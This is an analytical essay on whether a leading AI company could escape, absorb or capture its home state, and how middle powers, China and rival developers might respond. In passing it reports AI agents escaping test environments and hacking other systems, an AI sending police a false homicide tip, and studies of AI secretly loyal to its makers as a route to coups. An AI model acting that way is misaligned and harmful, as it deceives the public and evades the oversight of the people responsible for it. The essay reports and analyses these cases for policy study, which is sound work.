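A lead of months looks particularly short for building weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, imagines robot factories producing billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors, and argues that superintelligence could give its holder a decisive advantage even over a country with nuclear weapons. But Aschenbrenner expects this to take "a matter of years", and he has in mind a nation with an industrial base and an army. A company would have to build its factories in some country, buy materials from many suppliers and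 find somewhere to test its weapons, all without its government stopping it. It could shorten the process by designing weapons that existing factories can make, or by taking control of weapons the government already has.

### How a government comes to depend on a supplier

A company might also gain independence without building weapons. Suppose a country's armed forces, tax office and power grid all run on one company's AI, and attackers elsewhere have AI good enough to defeat anything weaker than that company's. Shutting the company down would leave the country open to attack, so the company would have no effective superior.

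A government depends on a company in this way only if the company's AI is much better than the second best. If a rival's model can keep the attackers out, the government can switch to it, with some expense and disruption. Officials could also keep older software running as a reserve, although a reserve that nobody practises with tends to be useless in an emergency.

The same gap gives officials a reason to tolerate dependence. Buying the second-best AI might save them from relying on one company but leave them weaker than a foreign rival that bought the best. Cotra therefore proposes requiring AI companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with outsiders checking that the models do. She also wants any model that a company uses internally to be on sale to everyone, so that the company can't reserve its best AI for itself. Both rules would make it less dangerous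 for the government to rely on one company, though neither would give it a second supplier.

### What could break the chain

Close rivals are the most obvious obstacle. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* disputes the objection that new technologies usually spread through trade and theft, that other projects are only slightly behind, and that coalitions can offset the leader's advantage. The objection describes 2026 well, but it would be weaker if the doubling time fell to a few weeks, because a project slightly behind the leader could then be far less capable.

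Theft could erase a company's lead almost overnight. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every frontier AI laboratory in the United States. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training an AI that replaces human researchers, and perhaps the model itself. But China would also need chips to use what it stole, and in May 2025 it had only about a fifth as much AI computing power as the United States. So theft would give China AI nearly as good as the leader's, but at first China couldn't run as much of it. A rival American company with plenty of chips could benefit from a leak even more.

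A company's secrets might become harder to steal as AI took over its research. One reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued on the forum LessWrong that leaks would fall sharply once no human knew the important ones, since a foreign agency can't recruit a spy in a workforce of AIs. Better AI would also help the company defend its network. If so, the risk of theft is greatest before the lead becomes very valuable.

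The company's chips and electricity are harder to hide than its secrets. Staff could smuggle a model abroad, but running enough copies to do research would take a large data centre and as much power as a town. Police can find such a building from its electricity use. The AI stops when somebody disconnects the power, no matter how capable it is, unless the company can prevent or punish this. The company therefore has to get through a period when its AI is already alarming but the company cannot yet protect its data centres.

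To defy its government, a company would also need its employees to cooperate. Some would surely refuse, and others would tell the authorities. Amodei similarly argues that trained soldiers are more likely than automated drones to object to an unlawful order. But a company that automated its research would need fewer people. In an interview excerpted in *News You Can Use* (2025), Davidson said it was surprisingly plausible that a tiny group, "possibly just one person", could gain extreme control over how AI works and who uses it.

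The company might also be unable to control its AI. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that present methods don't produce AI that does what its operators intend. If so, a company could build AI that nobody could resist but be unable to direct it. The company would then have no more power than the government, and an analyst looking for a new pole would have to consider the AI system instead.

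If a company with an AI lead fails to become independent of its state, I think the most likely reason is that the state acted early. In 2014 Christiano thought that a firm on its way to economic dominance was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to seize everyone else's. Aschenbrenner predicted that a national AI project would exist in some form by 2027 or 2028. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* disputes his comparison with the atomic bomb and asks which step in building advanced AI would be hard for a rival country to copy. If the hard steps are making chips and building enormous data centres, a government could control those instead of taking over the laboratories, and either approach would stop a company from becoming independent.

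But officials have to notice the danger in time. Segal points out that the laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do, so a sudden advance could catch governments unprepared. The commerce secretary's letter of June 2026 restricted only foreign nationals, so Anthropic's American employees could have kept using the two models for research. A company that stopped selling its best AI and used it only internally would be harder for officials to monitor and would escape most of the rules on sales.

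So far, the warning signs have been public. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress, and METR published its conclusions even though much of the evidence stayed secret. If a government still failed to act, it would more likely be because it was divided, dependent on the company or friendly with the company's leaders than because it didn't know. Congress would have time to pass a law if the chain of events took two years, but if it took only three months, it might be over before Congress held its first hearing.

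### Independence, absorption and capture

A company with an overwhelming lead in AI could become independent of its state. It would then make its own decisions about war and peace, and no government could stop or direct it. If its capabilities ranked with those of the United States and China, a world with two poles would have three. If its capabilities were decisive, it would be the only pole.

If the government acted in time, it could instead absorb the company through ownership, contracts or binding orders. The company's AI would then add to American strength, and there would still be two poles. If the AI put the United States so far ahead that China no longer belonged in the top rank, the only pole would be the United States, not the company.

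The company might also capture its state, with its leaders taking control of the government and using its army, courts and taxes. The number of poles would stay the same, because one leadership would command both the company and the country. In 1911 the American banana merchant Samuel Zemurray financed a coup in Honduras that brought a friendlier president to power, and his company got the concessions it wanted. Honduras was a small country and Zemurray never governed it himself, but foreign governments still had only one Honduras to deal with. If an AI company captured the United States, Beijing would face the same aircraft carriers and the same AI as under absorption, but different people would control them.

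Cotra describes two ways in which the leading company could become dangerous. It could become independent by keeping its best AI to itself and developing weapons that threaten the US military. Or it could capture the government by selling it AI that is secretly loyal to the company, which she compares to having double agents run the whole US government. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied this second danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They warned that company executives, heads of government or generals could build AI openly loyal to themselves, hide loyalties in systems that the government or armed forces later adopt, or keep exclusive access to AI that is especially useful for seizing power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei himself has called AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments.

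For a company able to choose, capturing the state has large advantages over becoming independent of it. An independent company would have to secure its own energy, chips and defence in a country whose government regarded it as an enemy. A company that captured the state would get all of these at once, along with nuclear weapons and most citizens' habit of obeying the law. It could also find allies inside the government. Participants in the 2014 reading group debated whether the Spanish conquests in Mexico and Peru showed that a few hundred men with better technology could overthrow an empire. One objected that local rebels had joined the Spaniards in large numbers. Similarly, a company with better AI and the support of a president or a faction in the army might need a much smaller lead than one that had to fight the whole state.

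Capture and absorption can look identical from abroad, and even from Washington while the company and the government want the same things. When an elected leader gives an order that the company's leaders oppose, the AI and the people who run it follow the elected leader under absorption and the company under capture. If the loyalty is hidden, officials may not find out which situation they are in until they give such an order.

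## How states and rival companies would respond

If a company became a great power in its own right, other governments would have reason to arm and ally against it, as Indian rulers did against the East India Company. One test of whether a company is a pole is therefore whether other powers balance against the company itself and not only against its home state.

Whether states balance against an actor can be a misleading test of whether it is a pole. Dozens of countries formed a coalition against Islamic State in 2014, although it was far too weak to be a pole. Hardly any states balanced against the United States in the 1990s, when it was the only pole. Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats, which depend on a power's strength but also on how near it is, how easily it could attack and what it seems to want. A very strong company that looked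 harmless might therefore meet little resistance.

### What balancing against a company would look like

Internal balancing against a company means building the capacity to resist it. A government might train its own models, stockpile chips or harden its networks against the company's AI. In an alliance, several governments would pool such resources, or promise to cut the company off together if it attacked one of them. Bandwagoning means siding with the stronger party in the hope of protection or a share of the gains. A government might give a company cheap electricity, public data and favourable laws in return for early access to its models.

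Governments might do all of these things because they fear Washington rather than the company. The substitutes they accept are the best clue to which one they fear. A government that fears OpenAI can buy from Google, but one that fears the US government needs a supplier outside American jurisdiction. Washington's own position is another clue. A company that had escaped American control would threaten the United States first, so other governments would probably look to Washington as an ally against it.

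| Response | Aimed at the company | Aimed at Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Internal balancing | Builds its own models and meanwhile buys from the company's American rivals | Builds its own models and avoids all American suppliers |
| Alliance | Joins a coalition that welcomes the United States | Joins a coalition that leaves the United States out |
| Bandwagoning | Favours the company even when Washington objects | Offers Washington minerals, bases or support on export controls |

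### Middle powers after the export controls

Middle powers, such as Canada and Germany, have considerable resources but rank well below the United States and China. Some were planning their own AI before Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models on 12 June 2026. The European Commission published a plan to reduce dependence on American technology in the first days of June, and Canada followed a day later, according to PYMNTS's *Following EU, Canada Unveils AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026). The export controls made these plans look more urgent. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said the controls showed a need to "build out and diversify", according to Newsday's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026).

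Most of this activity fits the right-hand column of the table. France, for example, has begun requiring its civil servants to switch from Zoom and Microsoft Teams to a French video service. Zoom would have been a good enough substitute if Paris distrusted only Microsoft, but both companies are subject to American law.

The new alliances also leave the United States out. Canada and Germany have formed an AI alliance (Hogg 2026, *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*), and the Canadian developer Cohere bought the German company Aleph Alpha. On 30 October the EU and Canada agreed to cooperate on digital trade, infrastructure and regulation. Neither side explicitly mentioned the United States, but Scott's *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray* (2026) connects the agreement to their worsening relations with Washington. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*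 (2026) presents cooperation among middle powers as a way to preserve a choice between the United States and China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* says Canada aims to rely less on American technology giants, which in practice is much the same goal.

Countries that had made arrangements directly with Anthropic learned that they could not rely on them without Washington's consent. Winter-Levy and two colleagues recount that the company had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the cut-off. They advise middle powers to look for chokepoints, parts of the AI supply chain that others cannot easily replace, so that the United States would hesitate to cut these countries off. The Netherlands has one in ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

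Few countries could match the leading developers on their own. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate that the cost of leading models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At those rates, a project that costs $1 billion today would cost between $8 billion and $43 billion in three years. They recommend cheaper measures, including negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional computing power and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

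Open-weight models protect a country from both the developer and the developer's government, because neither can switch off a downloaded copy. A government that adopts one may therefore fear either or both. The best of these models are Chinese and somewhat weaker than the American leaders. In July, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, a simulated network attack with 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that by December Kimi K3's successor was about three months behind the best closed models overall.

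Some Europeans would rather bandwagon. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues that Europe has the data and expertise for industrial AI but lacks frontier models of its own. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, attacks this thinking as a plan to tie European industry to American laboratories. Such a bargain would give companies European data and building permits, so it appears to be bandwagoning with them. But Washington could cancel the benefits, as it did in June, so Europe would depend on Washington's goodwill at least as much as on the companies'.

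### Company heads at the G7 summit

Photographs from the G7 summit at Évian, France, suggest otherwise. At a working lunch on 17 June, Donald Trump sat between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic sat beside the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Altman also met separately with many of the national leaders. Axios' *New global order* (2026) concluded that the companies were "now the equivalent of nation-states", the strongest version of the technopolar thesis.

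The lunch at Évian had a precedent. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, notes that G7 leaders held a formal session with internet executives at Deauville in 2011. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, attended, and six years later the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion. The head of Synthesia, a British company that makes AI video software, was also a guest at Évian, although nobody would call the company a great power.

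The leaders' requests are better evidence than the seating plan. They repeatedly told Altman that they wanted AI companies to be dependable partners, which suggests they thought the companies had some freedom to choose. But they also acted as though Washington controlled access to the companies' models. European leaders asked the United States to share access to the newest models, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). The G7 also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

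Altman told the leaders that OpenAI would "be governed by the laws of the United States". Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reports that Amodei and Hassabis proposed an American-led coalition to set rules for AI, but that the lunch produced nothing binding. A company can want American leadership without being subordinate to the United States, as Britain did when it helped found NATO. Promising to obey American law is different, because no great power accepts another's law. But Altman gave up nothing by making that promise, and a company that hoped to escape American control would have every reason to make it too.

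Only governments adopted the summit's nine joint statements. Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, said that a group of democracies would also build a platform for common standards on frontier models, partly to keep the models away from authoritarian regimes. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was still discussing a new safety organisation with other governments, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). An alliance against the companies would presumably have excluded them from the summit. These plans depend on the companies' cooperation and are aimed mainly at third parties.

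### European action against American developers

The European Commission has come closer to singling out companies. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. OpenAI's agents reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

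Since August the European Commission has had the power to examine general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). If Anthropic earned its third-quarter revenue in every quarter of a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. The law exempts research, so it is unclear whether these powers cover tests inside a laboratory.

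The European Commission's action targets OpenAI and Anthropic, and Washington did nothing to provoke it, but it is regulation rather than balancing. The Commission expects the companies to answer its questions, and they can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. States also penalise one another, as Europe has done with sanctions on Russia, but they don't expect the target to accept their authority.

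If the European Commission fined Anthropic, the company could refuse to pay and withdraw its models from Europe. If European hospitals and banks then suffered so badly that the Commission gave in, the Commission would learn that it had less authority than it thought. The US government could also respond to the fine with tariffs on European goods, which would treat Anthropic's interests as American ones. Tariffs are the more likely of the two responses, since Trump threatened them over European digital rules in 2025.

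### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that can't build its own frontier AI might still be able to damage somebody else's. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence based on this possibility, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

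Hendrycks and colleagues argue that one state's AI project endangers the others. If the project succeeds, the state might be able to dominate them, and if the state loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project before it finishes. They could secretly spoil a training run, hack the data centre or, at the extreme, bomb it. A state that expects this response gains little from racing for dominance, so it holds back. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already close to this situation because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

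"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends three measures to keep deterrence stable between states that threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. States should say clearly what would trigger an attack, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. In the United States, companies decide where to build data centres and what to run in them, so Washington would have to impose the last two measures on private firms.

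Hendrycks and colleagues describe a contest between states, although they note that powerful corporations are paying for several projects to build superintelligence. They don't expect voluntary pauses by industry to change the race between governments. This raises the question of whom Beijing should threaten if Anthropic started an alarming training run without Washington's approval.

A threat works only on somebody who can stop the project. In 2026 that includes the US government, which shut down access to two models with one letter. Beijing could reasonably tell Washington to stop Anthropic or share the blame. The United States held Afghanistan's Taliban government responsible for a private group in the same way after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it demanded that the Taliban hand over al-Qaeda's leaders and invaded when they refused. If Washington had lost the ability to stop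 the company, Beijing would have to threaten the company directly or quietly help Washington sabotage it.

Private ownership might also make an attack more tempting if the attacker expects weaker retaliation. Suppose China's leaders think a project has a 20 percent chance of giving its owner dominance, an outcome they rate as a loss of 100. Sabotage would halve that chance, reducing their expected loss from 20 to 10. They would hold back if they expected Washington to avenge an attack on a company's data centre as it would one on an air base, inflicting a loss of 15, but would go ahead if they expected it to treat the attack as an ordinary crime, inflicting a loss of 5.

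They would be unwise to count on the milder response. In 2014 hackers wiped thousands of computers at Sony Pictures, a Hollywood studio owned by a Japanese company. The US government blamed North Korea and imposed new sanctions on it within weeks.

### Whose capabilities rivals think they face

China might treat a company's AI as American even if Washington had no control over it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite research finding that Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017, to American state power. Google owned DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, but DeepMind was in London and the program only played Go, a board game. Rivals have better reasons to make the connection now. For instance, Newman reports that Anthropic said it had disrupted an Iranian plot to use Claude against US Navy warships.

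The behavioural test, which looks only for balancing against a company, can miss a new pole if other states are slow to recognise it. If a company did break free of Washington, China might go on building missiles against the United States for years because it hadn't noticed the break or didn't believe it.

Patell and Guest mainly examine how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them, a strategy they call restraint. They identify two difficulties. A promise made today may look worthless to rivals because, once AI has made the United States much stronger, it could gain enormously by breaking the promise and face little punishment. Its intentions may also change under new leaders.

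Both difficulties would be worse for a company. Its owners can sell their shares, and its directors can replace the chief executive overnight. It also has no voters, and perhaps no allies, to punish it for breaking its word. But American courts can enforce some of its promises, as long as it obeys the courts' rulings.

The assurances that Beijing seeks could show who it thinks controls the AI companies. A promise from Washington would satisfy Beijing only if Beijing believed that Washington controlled them. If Chinese diplomats also asked Anthropic for guarantees about how it would use its AI, they would be treating the company as a power with intentions of its own.

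### Limits negotiated between companies

Rival developers also respond to one another in ways that can look much like balancing, but this is not evidence that they are poles, because firms can compete fiercely while the law protects all of them from violence. A company that falls behind may buy more chips, join forces with another or sell itself to the leader. OpenAI's 2018 charter even promised a kind of bandwagoning, in which OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values and start helping it if that project came close to human-level AI first. Carmakers also build new factories and form partnerships when a rival pulls ahead, and they are not usually considered poles.

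Negotiations about how capable AI may become are more unusual. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web described the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

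OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a passage has two words, and the model gives the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The product is 1/16, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would bar developers from going below a set perplexity until they had proved their safeguards.

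Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. This can make a model much better at tasks such as writing software without making it better at predicting text.

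Something similar happened after the First World War. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships but not the number of cruisers, so the naval powers competed to build cruisers and needed another treaty in 1930 to limit those as well.

American developers are also setting up ways to supervise themselves. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's company are working on different versions of a voluntary system, and that Trump has approved a basic framework for it. Weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. The White House then said it was "not optional" for companies to report such incidents and repair the harm.

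### Arms control or cooperation under law

OpenAI's proposal could be an early form of arms control between powers. The actors that hold the dangerous capability would bargain over what to count and how to check it, and each would keep to the limits only as long as the others did. Kaplan's reply, which offers data and disputes the metric, would fit easily into a negotiation over missiles.

Rival companies could equally be cooperating under the law of their home state, as firms in dangerous industries commonly do. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's reactors. The institute has been quite effective, partly because a federal regulator can close a plant that ignores it.

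For now the evidence favours cooperation under law. Competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking American antitrust law, so the developers, unlike great powers, may need the government's permission to negotiate a deal. The Defense Production Act, which Washington threatened to use against Anthropic in February, also lets the government approve certain agreements between companies and shield them from antitrust claims.

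AI companies would still write most of the content of the rules. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, points out that states retain formidable power over markets, strategic inputs and the firms themselves, while a few companies decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards. A government that doesn't understand a model well enough to set a limit may approve the one its developers suggest. The companies would then have a great deal of influence, but within a legal system that can overrule them.

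The two readings predict different outcomes if the agreement conflicts with a government order. Suppose the three leading developers agree on a limit, and the president, worried about China, orders one of them to exceed it. If the company obeys, or refuses and wins in court, the agreement operates under American law. If the company loses in court but still refuses, and the government can neither compel nor punish it, the agreement binds the companies more tightly than their own state does. A company's response to a breach by another would also help distinguish the readings. It might sue or complain to Washington, or it might sabotage the cheat's data centre, with no government able to stop it.

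Whom foreign governments choose to negotiate with would help settle whether a company counts as a pole. During the Cold War, Moscow negotiated over American missiles with Washington and never with Lockheed, which built many of them. Washington could make Lockheed comply with an agreement, and Beijing has the same reason to deal with Washington today. If Beijing one day insisted on Anthropic's signature as well as the president's, because it doubted that the president could make the company comply, it would be treating Anthropic as a separate power.
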